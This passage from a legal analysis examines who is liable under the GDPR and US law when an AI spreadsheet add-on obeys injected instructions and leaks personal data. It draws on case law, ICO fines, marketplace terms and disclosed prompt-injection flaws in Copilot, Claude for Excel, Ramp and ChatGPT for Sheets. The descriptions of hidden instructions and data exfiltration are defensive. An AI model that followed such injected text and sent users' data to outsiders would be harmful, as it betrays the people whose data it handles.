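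Article 28(4) requires the developer to impose on the model provider the same data protection obligations it has accepted itself. If the provider fails to meet them, the developer remains "fully liable" to the customer. Suppose the developer's contract with the customer requires prompts to be deleted after 30 days, but the provider keeps them for a year and a thief steals them in the eleventh month. The customer can claim from the developer even if it has no contract with the provider.

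This rule is less useful in an ordinary injection case. It applies only if the provider failed to meet an obligation, and a model that mistakes data for instructions may still work as well as the provider promised. The rule also gives rights only to the customer, so the 40,000 affected people would need to claim under Article 82, the GDPR's rule on compensation, which the EDPB expressly left out of its opinion.

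### Fining the customer for a processor's acts

Lithuania's national public health centre asked a company to develop a Covid-19 app in 2020. The app went public, but the health centre never completed the purchase. The country's data protection authority fined the health centre €12,000 and the company €3,000. The health centre objected that it had not bought the app or handled the data.

In *Case C-683/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the health centre could still be a controller if it had helped decide what the app was for and how it would work. It could have avoided that role by expressly objecting before the app became public. For an employer, a clear ban on an add-on, ideally with a technical block, is therefore better evidence of objection than merely not approving it.

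The Court also held that a regulator can fine a controller for what its processor does on its behalf, as long as the infringement was intentional or negligent. The controller doesn't answer for processing that the processor carried out for its own purposes, in a way incompatible with the arrangements the controller had set, or in a way that nobody could reasonably think the controller had agreed to. British courts don't have to follow this judgment, because it came after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account.

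The exceptions give the customer an argument against the $400,000 fine, because no reasonable person would think that it had agreed to send its files to a thief. They would not protect it from a fine for its own failings, such as choosing the developer without any checks. (The security standard that regulators apply is a separate matter.)

### Has the add-on acted outside its instructions?

Probably the hardest question in this area of law is whether an add-on that obeys injected text has acted outside the controller's instructions. The question arises under two provisions of the GDPR, which set different tests. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the GDPR by deciding the purposes and means of processing itself becomes the controller of that processing. Under Article 82(2), a processor is liable to affected people if it has breached a duty that the GDPR places on processors or has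 acted "outside or contrary to lawful instructions of the controller".

If the developer's security was poor, the first part of Article 82(2) is enough to make it liable, without any argument about instructions. The question of instructions matters when the developer's security was reasonable and the attack still worked. That could easily happen, since according to Hennis, the AEPD says no measure completely removes the risk of hidden instructions.

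The developer arguably acted outside the customer's instructions. A processor may handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, and none of them told this developer to send data to an attacker. Article 82(2) does not mention intention or fault when it refers to acting outside instructions. The developer can't blame the model's independence either, because the AEPD's position, as Inside Privacy summarises it, is that an agent's technical autonomy doesn't change who is responsible for what it does. If the add-on is the developer's tool, then the developer sent the data. The AEPD also lists prompt injection among the threats from "unauthorised processing", but that heading in a catalogue of risks doesn't decide who is liable.

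The developer would answer that it was the victim of an attack and decided nothing. The attacker chose the purpose, and the customer had picked a tool designed to read documents and act on them. In the PromptArmor demonstration, the user told ChatGPT to follow the workflow in the imported sheet. The developer also has a good argument from the structure of Article 82(2). If every unwanted disclosure counted as acting outside instructions, a processor would be liable for any successful attack, however good its security, and the separate rule on breaches of its own duties would add very little.

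A claimant could reply that an injection differs from a burglary because the developer's own software sends the data, with a valid token. Older attacks worked in a similar way. SQL injection, for example, makes a company's own database run an attacker's commands. In 2015 attackers used it to steal the data of about 157,000 customers of TalkTalk, a British telecoms company. The ICO treated the incident as a security failure and fined TalkTalk £400,000. TalkTalk was a controller, so the ICO didn't have to consider whether it had followed anyone's instructions, but the case shows how a regulator is likely to approach such an attack.

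The argument under Article 28(10) looks weak, since it is hard to say that a developer decided the purpose of a theft from its own customer. Under Article 82(2), the developer probably has the better case if it was given only a general instruction, such as to help staff edit spreadsheets. A specific instruction would weaken that case considerably. If the contract forbids the add-on to send data to servers outside a short list, or the customer has turned on a setting that requires approval before the add-on runs a script, an add-on that breaks either rule has acted contrary to an instruction, even if an attacker wrote the text that triggered it. Turning off automatic edits, as in the PromptArmor demonstration, is a less certain instruction because it may not cover scripts, so a customer would do better to write the prohibition into its contract.

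The model provider is in a stronger position than the developer because it followed the developer's instructions to take text from the add-on and return an answer. The add-on then carried out the command.

For the affected people, the $2 million in compensation may depend on this point. If the developer acted outside its instructions, they can claim from it even if its security was adequate. Otherwise, they have to prove that it breached one of its own duties, or claim from the customer. A controller involved in unlawful processing is liable unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. But a leak does not by itself prove that anyone broke the law. If the customer and the developer both show that their precautions were adequate, the 40,000 people may get nothing under the GDPR. (Where several parties are liable, each may have to pay the full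 amount first and recover shares from the others later.)

### Who must tell whom, and by when

A leak caused by injected text is a personal data breach under the GDPR if it discloses personal data to someone not entitled to it. Under Article 33, a processor that becomes aware of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected without undue delay.

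Suppose the developer discovers the leak at 9 a.m. on Monday and tells the customer at 3 p.m. on Tuesday. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the customer normally becomes aware of the leak when its processor, here the developer, informs it. The customer then has 72 hours, until 3 p.m. on Friday, to notify the regulator. The developer's 30 hours do not count against the customer, but the developer may have to explain the delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only of breaches likely to cause a high risk.

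The model provider may be the first to notice something wrong. The EDPB points out that the GDPR's definition of a processor includes sub-processors, which suggests the provider has to tell the customer. But the provider may know only the developer's name, so under the contracts the warning usually goes through the developer. Each extra step takes time, which is one reason the EDPB wants controllers to have the details of the whole chain at hand.

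The first notification will often be incomplete. The customer has to give the approximate number of people affected, but after an injection it may know only that the add-on opened a dozen workbooks. Article 33 allows it to supply information in stages, so it can report the breach on Friday and add the figure of 40,000 when the developer hands over its logs.

A flaw alone does not trigger these notification duties. PromptArmor's report to OpenAI described no actual theft, so it would not have triggered them. If a similar report described a real leak and the developer left it unread for 19 days, the customer's 72-hour notification period would not have begun. The developer might say that it was also unaware of the leak, but a regulator would want to know why nobody was reading the reports.

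### The United States: owners, holders and service providers

Every US state has a law on notifying people of data breaches. These laws generally require a business that owns or licenses data to tell the people affected, and a business that only maintains the data to tell the owner. In the invented case, the customer would own the data and the host would maintain it, as would the developer if it stores parts of the files. A model provider that deletes each prompt as soon as it has replied could argue that it never maintained the data. That argument would fail under the GDPR, because handling data for a few seconds is enough to make a company a processor.

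California's deadlines, which the state tightened from January 2026, show how the two systems compare:

| Who must tell whom | EU and UK | California |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier tells customer | Without undue delay | Immediately after discovery |
| Customer tells regulator | Within 72 hours, where feasible, unless a risk is unlikely | Within 15 days of telling residents, if more than 500 are affected |
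| Customer tells affected people | Without undue delay, if the risk is high | Within 30 days of discovering or learning of the breach |

California's duty covers fewer kinds of data. It applies to a person's name combined with details such as a social security number or medical information, and to login details for online accounts. A leaked workbook of names and past purchases could require a notification to the French regulator but none in California.

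Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, the counterpart to a processor is a *service provider*. A service provider handles personal information for a business under a written contract that forbids it to sell the information or use it for other purposes. The contract is part of the definition, so if an employee accepts consumer terms without those restrictions, the developer is not a service provider, even if it does the same work. It could still be a processor under the GDPR, because that status depends on what the developer does. Virginia's privacy law is closer to the European model. It uses the terms "controller" and "processor" and makes the distinction depend on the facts.

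The Californian law is also more lenient towards the customer. A business is generally not liable under it for a service provider's violations if, when it handed over the information, it had no reason to believe that the provider intended to commit them. A developer whose add-on follows a planted instruction does not intend a violation. Under the state's regulations, however, a business that never enforces its contract or uses its rights to audit or test the provider's systems may lose this defence. Even with the defence, the business still has its own duty to keep the data reasonably secure.

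A customer with 50 users may not fall under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The Act applies to businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, those that buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or those that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. The GDPR has no such threshold, so the same company would be a controller with the full set of duties in Ireland, while in California it might have to comply only with the state's breach notification law and general security rules.

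## What counts as adequate security

The GDPR requires a company to have security that suits the risk. A company that meets this standard has not broken its security duties, even if a thief succeeds. Article 5(1)(f) requires "appropriate security" for personal data, and Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for showing that it has provided it. Article 32 sets out the duty in more detail and extends it to processors, so in the invented case it covers the customer, the host, the developer and the model provider.

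Under Article 32, a company has to consider how likely a breach is and how badly it could hurt people. It can also take account of the cost of a measure, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the "state of the art", meaning what security specialists know and can do at the time. The article gives encryption and regular testing as examples but contains no checklist. A clinic's patient records need more protection than a florist's delivery list, and precautions that were adequate in 2022 may be inadequate once a new kind of attack is well known.

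### A breach does not prove bad security

The leading judgment is *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (Case C-340/21), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in 2023. In July 2019 Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the national revenue agency's systems and published personal data online. The breach affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone might misuse her data, or even blackmail or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because outsiders had carried out the attack and partly because she had not proved any failure in the agency's security.

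The CJEU rejected both reasons but left the agency a defence. A breach alone does not prove that security was inadequate, because the GDPR requires controllers to manage risk, not to eliminate it. The controller must still prove that its measures were appropriate, even when an individual sues it for compensation. The Court thought the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims, who rarely know what happened inside the organisation, had to prove that the measures were inadequate.

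National courts must judge a controller's security measures in two steps. They first identify the risks of the particular processing, including how likely and how severe a breach would be, and then ask whether the measures suited those risks. The court must examine how the measures worked in practice, so a description of what the controller meant to do is not enough. An expert's report can help, but a court can't treat it as automatically decisive.

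An outsider's attack does not by itself excuse the controller. The controller is liable if its own breach of the GDPR made the attack possible, but it can avoid liability by proving that the breach did not cause the damage. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that fear of a possible misuse of personal data* (2023), the Court also held that fear of misuse can count as damage. Neither this judgment nor the Court's Lithuanian ruling binds UK courts.

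In the invented case, the customer would have to show why it chose the add-on, what permissions it granted and what it did to limit the danger. The 40,000 people would not have to explain how the add-on works. A customer that made a sensible choice but kept no record of it could lose. If the injected text was white on a white background, training staff to spot suspicious documents would probably not have helped, so a customer that never trained them could argue that this failure did not cause the leak.

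It is less clear whether a developer sued as a processor must also prove that its security was adequate. The CJEU relied on Articles 5(2), 24(1) and 32(1), and the first two bind only controllers. The developer could therefore argue that claimants must prove its security was inadequate. Claimants would answer that Article 32 binds processors too, and that outsiders know even less about a developer's systems than about those of the clinic or accounting firm they deal with. The claimants' argument seems stronger, but the judgment does not settle the question.

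### Reasonable security in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 32. The nearest is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, applies it to data security. A company that promises strong security and doesn't provide it deceives its customers. Even without a promise, poor security can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC usually calls the standard "reasonable security".

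In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue the hotel group Wyndham over three hacks, rejecting the company's argument that it had no fair notice of what the law required. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, because the order required the company to make its security reasonable without specifying how. The FTC can therefore apply a broad standard, but it has to be specific when it orders a company to change.

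The FTC can bring such a case against both customers and suppliers. In 2014 it settled with GMR Transcription Services, which it accused of failing to make a contractor protect medical files. In 2024 it took action against Blackbaud, a supplier that stores data for charities and schools. In the invented case, the affected people could not have avoided the injury, because they had never heard of the add-on. The developer would have a stronger argument about benefits, because the FTC would weigh the risk against the add-on's value to all its users, not just this customer's 50 employees.

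The FTC Act helps victims less than the GDPR does. The FTC has to prove that the security was unreasonable, and individuals cannot sue under the Act. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It typically obtains an order requiring the company to run a security programme for up to 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company disobeys.

### Ticketmaster and the chatbot on the payment page

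The most useful European example of a regulator judging a company over someone else's add-on also involves a chatbot, though an older kind that matched customers' questions to help articles. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020), Ticketmaster UK bought the chatbot from Inbenta and put it on several pages of its website, including the payment page. The chatbot's code came from Inbenta's servers. In February 2018 an attacker added code there that copied whatever customers typed on the page, including card numbers and security codes.

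Ticketmaster received plenty of warnings. In April the online bank Monzo reported fraud on about 50 customers' cards. It then found that one customer had mistyped a card's expiry date on Ticketmaster's site, and that a fraudster had later tried to use the card with the same wrong date. In May Ticketmaster assured a Twitter user that the suspicious code was a help widget, not a virus. The user replied that the file contained an extra line that sent information to an outsider's website.

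Ticketmaster hired four forensic firms, but at first limited their work to Windows systems and a suspected breach in Australia, which excluded the chatbot's code. By early June the firms had scanned 117 terabytes of data and found no malware. On 22 June Barclaycard reported about 37,000 cases of known fraud. The next day Ticketmaster put card details through its own payment page, watched where the data went, and found the malicious code. The ICO calculated that Ticketmaster took about nine weeks from Monzo's notification to run this simple test.

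The attack may have affected up to 9.4 million customers in Europe, including 1.5 million in the UK. Barclays alone identified about 60,000 compromised cards. The ICO fined Ticketmaster £1.25 million in November 2020, reduced from a proposed £1.5 million because of the pandemic. The fine covered only the last four weeks of the breach, since the GDPR did not apply until 25 May 2018. It was much smaller than the £20 million British Airways had to pay that autumn, but the law firm Stephenson Harwood calculated in *An analysis of the Monetary Penalty Notice* (2020) that it was 1.2% of Ticketmaster's turnover, compared with 0.25% for the airline.

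Ticketmaster argued that the criminals were to blame and, if anyone else was, Inbenta. Inbenta had promised in its contract to keep its software free of malware, had passed Ticketmaster's vetting and held a security certificate. Ticketmaster also accused Inbenta of giving false assurances once reports of trouble came in. It said the attack was novel and that it could not have foreseen that criminals would tamper with code on a trusted supplier's servers. It also said it could not see the changes Inbenta made to that code.

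Inbenta blamed Ticketmaster. TechCentral.ie's *Ticketmaster scrambles to notify users after data breach* quotes Inbenta's chief executive, Jordi Torras, who said that Ticketmaster had put the script on its payment page without telling Inbenta, which would have advised against this because of the greater risk. Emails that Ticketmaster gave the ICO suggested that Inbenta probably did know. Ticketmaster was responsible for protecting its payment page in either case, so the ICO did not need to decide who was right.

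The ICO did not accept the supplier's contractual promise as a substitute for technical protection, because a contract cannot stop malicious code from running. It also gave little weight to the certificate, which concerned information security management and did not apply directly to software development. Ticketmaster had last completed a periodic vetting of Inbenta in 2013. It could not show that it had assessed the risk of putting the chatbot on the payment page, although the payment card industry's security standard required such an assessment.

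To show that the attack was foreseeable, the ICO listed twelve publications about the dangers of outside scripts and suppliers, the earliest from 2014. Some were official guidance, others were blog posts, and one was a question on a programmers' forum about whether such scripts could steal card details. It was enough that specialists had described this type of attack and that Ticketmaster ought to have known about it, even if nobody had attacked Inbenta's chatbot before.

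Ticketmaster also had ways to protect itself without controlling Inbenta's servers. It could have used subresource integrity, in which the customer's browser refuses to run a script that no longer matches a known fingerprint. Ticketmaster said this was unworkable because it would have to update the fingerprint whenever Inbenta changed its code, but it did not know how often that happened. It could also have isolated the chatbot from the rest of the page or, at very little cost, left it off the payment page, since taking a payment doesn't require a chatbot.

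In its decision, the ICO said that it had to avoid judging with hindsight, that not every security breach breaks the GDPR, and that it would not expect Ticketmaster to inspect Inbenta's private source code.

No court ruled on the regulator's reasoning. Ticketmaster appealed, but the tribunal paused the appeal in 2021 to await a High Court claim by 795 customers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. In that claim, Ticketmaster sued Inbenta, which counterclaimed. Decision Marketing's *Ticketmaster settles breach payout but denies liability* reports that the group of customers grew to more than 1,000 and settled on confidential terms, with Ticketmaster still denying liability. Clark's *Ticketmaster settles with contractor Inbenta in UK data-breach case* (2022) reports that Ticketmaster and Inbenta also settled with each other. Ticketmaster then withdrew its appeal and paid the fine, three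 months after settling with its customers, according to Decision Marketing's *Ticketmaster drops GDPR appeal and pays £1.25m fine*. Because of the settlements, the public doesn't know how much of the cost Inbenta bore.

The customer in the invented case is in much the same position as Ticketmaster. It chose someone else's add-on and decided where to use it, so the developer's promise of good security would not satisfy a regulator, even if it helped the customer recover money later. But the customer has 50 users, not millions, and no industry standard covers its situation as precisely as the card industry's rules covered Ticketmaster's. An injection may also be over in minutes, whereas Ticketmaster ignored weeks of warnings. Subresource integrity would not have detected the injection, because it leaves the add-on's code unchanged.

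### Fines on processors

A developer can't assume that the regulator will fine only its customer. The ICO fined a processor for the first time in March 2025, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The processor, Advanced, provides IT services to the National Health Service and other organisations. The ICO's *Advanced Computer Software Group Limited* (2025) records a £3.07 million fine for failings that put 79,404 people's information at risk. Hackers had entered in August 2022 through a customer account without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

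Advanced's customers had their own duty to protect the data, but Slaughter and May note that this did not reduce Advanced's responsibility. Advanced also suggested that some customers were reluctant to accept multi-factor authentication, but the regulator gave this very little weight. A developer might similarly argue that its customers disliked approval requests and wanted an add-on that worked without them. After the Advanced decision, that looks like a poor excuse for a dangerous default setting. The fine started at over £6 million and fell after Advanced made its case and agreed not to appeal.

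In October 2025 the ICO fined the outsourcing company Capita, which admitted liability, £8 million as a controller and its pensions subsidiary £6 million as a processor over the same attack. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) reports that an employee accidentally downloaded a malicious file in March 2023. Capita's systems raised an alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the device, against a target of one hour. Meanwhile, the attacker gained administrator permissions and moved through the network, exploiting a weakness that Capita had been told about at least three times.

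The ICO found that the parent had broken Articles 5(1)(f) and 32, but that the subsidiary, as the processor, had broken only Article 32. In the EU, the maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the maximum for Article 32 is half that. A developer acting only as a processor will therefore usually face the lower maximum.

These fines follow no fixed rate per victim. They work out at about 13p for each person potentially affected at Ticketmaster, £2 at Capita and £39 at Advanced, whose stolen data included health information and details of how to get into people's homes. The $10 per person in the invented case is within that range, but it could be too low if the leaked files were medical records.

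### What the industry already knew about injection

If a regulator judged an injection case as the ICO judged Ticketmaster, a developer would find it very hard to call the attack novel. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. Researchers have also demonstrated it against several well-known office products:

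| Product | Weakness | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hidden instructions in an email could extract internal data without a click | Microsoft received the report in January 2025 and fixed the flaw by May |
| Claude for Excel | The approval screen did not show the outside address that would receive data | Anthropic improved the screen after the disclosure |
| Ramp Sheets AI | The assistant inserted formulas without asking for approval | Ramp fixed a flaw disclosed in February 2026 on 16 March |
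| ChatGPT for Google Sheets | The assistant could run an outsider's script | OpenAI missed a report of 8 May 2026, then removed script generation after publication |

The security company Aim Security found the Copilot flaw and named it EchoLeak. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. PromptArmor found the other three. Ramp took between two and six weeks to fix its flaw, and Microsoft took about four months. A slower fix isn't necessarily a worse one, since a change to a product with a huge number of users needs more testing. A regulator would care more whether the vendor limited the danger while it worked on the fix, for example by switching off the feature.

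The disclosures also show why asking the user for approval may not be an adequate safeguard. In the first test version of Claude for Excel, the user saw a request to add a visualization, with no indication that data would leave the workbook. According to PromptArmor, GPT for Excel and Sheets asks for approval to edit only once per session. Users can't sensibly approve an action that the screen doesn't describe, so a developer that relies on approval as its main protection would have to show that its users could see what they were agreeing to.

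Customers have less reason to follow security research than developers do. The ICO expected a company that took millions of card payments to know what specialists were writing about outside scripts, but it might not expect a small clinic to have read about Ramp. However, data protection regulators now publish the warnings too.

### If nobody can prevent it, is anyone at fault?

Developers can cite good authority that prompt injection cannot be fully prevented. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it might never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, because language models do not keep instructions separate from data. Later that month, in a post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI called prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully "solved" and compared it to scams. Spain's regulator has since taken a similar position.

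Test results partly support them. In Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025, strong injection attacks succeeded about one time in twenty when the attacker had a single attempt, and about a third of the time when the attacker had ten. Newer models may well do better, so a court would need figures for the model the add-on was using on the day of the leak.

Even a very low failure rate may not be enough for a popular add-on, because an attacker needs to succeed against only one of its many users. Suppose a model resists 99% of hostile documents and each attempt is independent. If the add-on's users open 300 such documents between them, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

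A developer could argue from this that it used the best model available, that even the best model sometimes follows injected text, and that the law cannot require the impossible. C-340/21 offers some support, because the CJEU held that controllers need only adopt measures intended to avoid breaches "in so far as it is at all possible".

But this argument treats the model as the only safeguard. Article 32 is about the risk to people, which depends on both how often attacks succeed and how much damage they can do. A developer that knows it can't stop every attack has more reason to limit what the model can do when one succeeds. David C similarly recommends ordinary safeguards outside the model that restrict the system's actions, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

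The programmer Simon Willison has explained that the most important restrictions prevent the "lethal trifecta", his name for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data by prompt injection, so removing any one of them stops the theft. A spreadsheet assistant has to read the customer's data and imported files to be of much use, but it can usually do without contacting unknown servers.

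Narrower permissions also reduce the damage when an attack succeeds, without any improvement in the model. Suppose the 40,000 people's records in the invented case were spread evenly over 12 workbooks, and the add-on could open only the workbook in use. The leak would have exposed about 3,300 people's records. At $75 each, the loss would have been about $250,000 instead of $3 million. The real saving would be somewhat smaller, because an investigation costs money however few people are affected.

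The developer's best answer is that restrictions make the assistant less useful. A customer may want it to combine figures from a dozen workbooks or fetch current exchange rates. Article 32 allows a company to consider the cost of a security measure, but it is debatable whether that includes the loss of a useful feature as well as the expense of building the safeguard. The Ticketmaster decision suggests that regulators will give little weight to a feature that is merely convenient. Ticketmaster called its chatbot a critical part of the customer's journey, and the ICO still thought the company should have considered leaving the chatbot off the payment page.

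There is also a precedent in office software, where the industry accepted that it had to restrict a useful feature to control a known danger. For decades, criminals have hidden malicious code in macros, small programs inside documents that automate routine tasks. PromptArmor recounts that the industry eventually blocked macros in files from the internet. That protection doesn't work against injected text, which contains no program.

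The argument that nobody is at fault therefore seems weak when an add-on could run outside scripts or open every file in the account but didn't need to. OpenAI removed script generation but kept the add-on, which suggests that the feature was not essential, although a regulator would have to ask whether this was clear before the disclosure. A developer that kept permissions narrow, blocked unknown servers and fixed reported flaws quickly, but lost data through a route that nobody had described, has a much stronger argument and may well have met its duty under Article 32.

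### Who controls each safeguard

No party can apply all of these measures alone. In the invented case, the four companies would divide them roughly as follows:

| Safeguard | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Training the model to resist injected text | Model provider |
| Screening prompts and replies for signs of attack | Model provider and developer |
| Choosing which permissions the add-on requests and which tools the model can use | Developer |
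| Showing the user what an action will do before it happens | Developer |
| Stopping formulas and scripts from contacting unknown servers | Host, and developer for its own add-on |
| Offering narrow permissions and keeping logs of requests | Host |
| Deciding which add-ons staff may use and on which files | Customer |

The developer controls the most important measures, because it decides what the model's commands can do. It also knows which model it is using and can read that model's published test results. If the provider reports that one attack in twenty succeeds, a developer that gives the model access to every file can't later complain that the model was unreliable.

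The model provider would be more exposed to liability if it had exaggerated the model's resistance to prompt injection or failed to disclose a known serious weakness. Otherwise, it can argue that it supplied a general tool, published the tool's limits and had no control over the add-on's permissions. A company such as OpenAI cannot use this defence when it builds both the model and the add-on.

The host controls some security measures that the developer cannot replace. A developer can stop its own add-on from writing formulas that send data to outside addresses, but only the host can require approval whenever any formula contacts a new address. The host also decides whether a developer can request access to a single file or must request access to all files. If the host offers only the broad permission, the developer has a better excuse for requesting it, though the developer could still leave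 out the feature that needs it.

The customer can't retrain the model or rewrite the approval screen, but the few technical controls it has can be effective. It can keep patient records out of any workbook the add-on can open, refuse a product that demands access to the whole account, and switch the add-on off when news of a flaw appears. A customer with 50 users can do all of this without a security department, so its small size would be a weak excuse for doing none of it.

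## Marketplace rules and the host platform's responsibility

A host that lists an add-on in its marketplace reviews the submission, decides which permissions a developer can request, shows the user a consent screen, and can suspend the add-on or cancel its tokens. A customer could easily take this as an assurance that the add-on is safe. Hosts deny that in their contracts, but the contracts alone don't determine whether the host is liable, because the affected people never signed them and a host can also be liable for its own design and advertising.

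### Does any step amount to a promise of safety?

According to Google's customer guide, its staff review every public add-on in the Workspace Marketplace before publication. The review covers whether the add-on works as its listing describes, follows the store's policies and passes a brand check. How closely security is checked depends on the permissions the add-on requests. If it requests "sensitive" data, such as calendar events, Google asks why it needs the data. Only a request for "restricted" data, such as all of a user's Gmail messages, leads to a security assessment, which the developer must renew every year.

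This leaves a gap for spreadsheets. Google classes access to all the files in a user's Drive as restricted, but not access that the user grants file by file. Its developer documentation has also classed permission to edit all of a user's spreadsheets as only sensitive. An add-on that can open workbooks of patient records might therefore reach the store without the assessment that an email app has to pass.

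Add-ons that have passed an independent security review can carry a badge. Google could face legal trouble if a badged add-on had not passed the review, but the badge doesn't guarantee that the add-on will resist the next hostile document. The same guide tells customers that they are "ultimately responsible for installing and using apps".

The host promises even less by offering a permission, since it is only making a kind of access possible. But the host itself decides which permissions to offer, and no developer can change that decision.

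The consent screen comes closest to a promise, because the host writes the description and its servers enforce the limit. If the screen mentions only the spreadsheets in which the user installed the add-on, but the token opens others, the host has misdescribed its own system. It is unknown whether this happened in the PromptArmor demonstration. If the screen accurately describes access to every spreadsheet, a customer that accepted has a weaker complaint, though it could still object that the screen did not mention text from strangers.

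The host reserves the power to suspend add-ons. Under the Workspace Marketplace's developer agreement of 14 August 2025, Google may remotely disable any product that it considers an "undue risk" to users' data, but is "not obligated to monitor" products (Google, 2025). A claimant would argue that a company that knows about a leak and can stop it has to act, whatever it agreed with the developer.

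### The rules for developers

Google supplements the developer agreement with an undated policy on user data. The main documents for developers on Salesforce's marketplace, AgentExchange (formerly AppExchange), are *Security Requirements for ISV Partners and AgentExchange Solutions* (Salesforce, 2023), effective from 9 August 2023, and the partner agreement dated 11 March 2024 (Salesforce, 2024). Salesforce calls these developers partners.

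The AI companies run directories too, which makes them hosts as well as model providers. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), updated on 17 December, cover apps and connectors that outside developers build for ChatGPT. Anthropic's Software Directory Terms and separate Software Directory Policy, both undated, cover connectors and plugins that work with its Claude models.

| Host | Security review | Reporting | Responsibility for claims |
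|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Reviews public add-ons, but requires a security assessment only for restricted data | Developer must promptly report known or suspected unauthorised access | Developer is "solely responsible" and indemnifies Google |
| Salesforce | Blocks installation from the marketplace until the add-on passes | Partner must name security contacts and confirm them every six months | Partner indemnifies Salesforce, which "makes no guarantees" about security |
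| OpenAI | May review or test at any time | Developer must promptly report vulnerabilities and breaches | Developer is "solely responsible" and indemnifies OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Carries out initial and ongoing reviews | Developer must accept and investigate vulnerability reports | Developer indemnifies Anthropic |

Microsoft grades the developers of add-ons for its office software at three levels. It verifies the publisher's identity, invites the publisher to answer questions about its own security, and offers a certification based on an outside assessor's yearly review of evidence. A customer needs to know which level an add-on has reached, because a verified publisher may have an insecure product.

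Google's user data policy deals most directly with injection. Its "required security measures" include protection against prompt injection, either through Google's own filter, Model Armor, or through another product. Developers must request only the permissions they need, have users confirm each use of a tool, and not use the data to train general AI models. A developer listed in Google's store can hardly claim it had no warning about injection. But the rule sets no performance standard, so a filter that misses half of all attacks might satisfy it. The rule also creates a difficulty for Google, because a claimant would ask how Google checks that developers comply.

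The duty to report incidents is of limited use. Google's rule concerns unauthorised access to the places where its users' data is stored. A developer might argue that an injected add-on had authorised access because it used a valid token. The wording leaves room for that argument, though it seems strained, since the stranger who directed the add-on had no authority. A flaw that nobody has exploited probably isn't an incident, so OpenAI might have had no duty under this rule to tell Google about PromptArmor's report of 8 May, even if it had read the report. In its own directory, OpenAI requires developers to report vulnerabilities as well as breaches, but only those related to their own servers and the requests ChatGPT sends to them.

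Anthropic requires developers to have a way to receive vulnerability reports from outsiders and to investigate them with "a reasonable standard of care". A developer that left a researcher's emails unread for 19 days would probably break this rule.

### Who benefits from these rules?

The rules mostly protect the host. In its agreement with Google, the developer promises to protect users' privacy and legal rights, but the only outsiders who may enforce the agreement, called third-party beneficiaries, are Google's group companies. The 40,000 people in the invented case probably could not sue the developer for breaking that promise. If Google removes a product because it is defective or malicious, the developer must refund what users paid in the year before the removal. For the customer in the invented case, that would be at most $18,000, or 0.6% of the total loss.

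The indemnities work in the opposite direction. Suppose the 40,000 people sued the host and won their $2 million. Under a clause like Google's, which covers "any third party claims arising out of or relating to your Product", the host could seek reimbursement from the developer. If the developer couldn't pay, the host would bear the loss despite the clause.

Anthropic's clause is even broader. It covers liabilities arising from the developer's software "or users' interactions with it". Suppose a connector delivers a customer's email containing injected text to Claude, which follows the text and leaks data through another connector. The email connector's developer did nothing wrong, and the model made the mistake. Read literally, the clause might still require that developer to cover Anthropic's loss. A court might well reject that reading, because judges are often reluctant to make one party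 pay for another's fault without very clear wording.

Anthropic's directory policy has the same gap. It prohibits connectors from containing hidden instructions, collecting unnecessary data, trying to extract a user's chat history or uploaded files, or making Claude fetch instructions from outside sources. These are sensible rules against dishonest developers, but an honest developer's email connector can comply with all of them and still deliver a criminal's message to Claude.

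Some of the risk comes from the AI company's own choices. According to Anthropic's connector documentation, the company stores the access tokens for remote connectors, so a theft from that store would resemble the theft from Drift, with Anthropic in Salesloft's position. If a connector doesn't specify which permissions it needs, Claude requests those published by the service's login server, which "may be broader than the connector strictly needs". The developer can prevent this by listing the permissions, but Anthropic chose the default. Users can revoke access at any time, and the documentation warns them that custom connectors link to "unverified" services.

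OpenAI limits its total liability to a developer to $100. Salesforce limits its own to the programme fees that the partner paid in the previous 12 months. It makes an exception for German partners, to whom it accepts unlimited liability for wilful misconduct and gross negligence, among other things, since German law restricts what standard terms can exclude. For people who browse or use AgentExchange, Salesforce's *Program Agreement* (2026), updated on 30 June, sets a general cap of $10 unless more specific terms apply. (What customers agree to when they buy the platform itself is a separate matter.)

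OpenAI requires indemnities from the developers in its own directory, and it published ChatGPT for Google Sheets in Google's marketplace, where the standard agreement requires the same of OpenAI. OpenAI is large enough that it may have negotiated different terms with Google. Small developers usually can't negotiate, and Anthropic states that it negotiates its directory terms only in rare cases.

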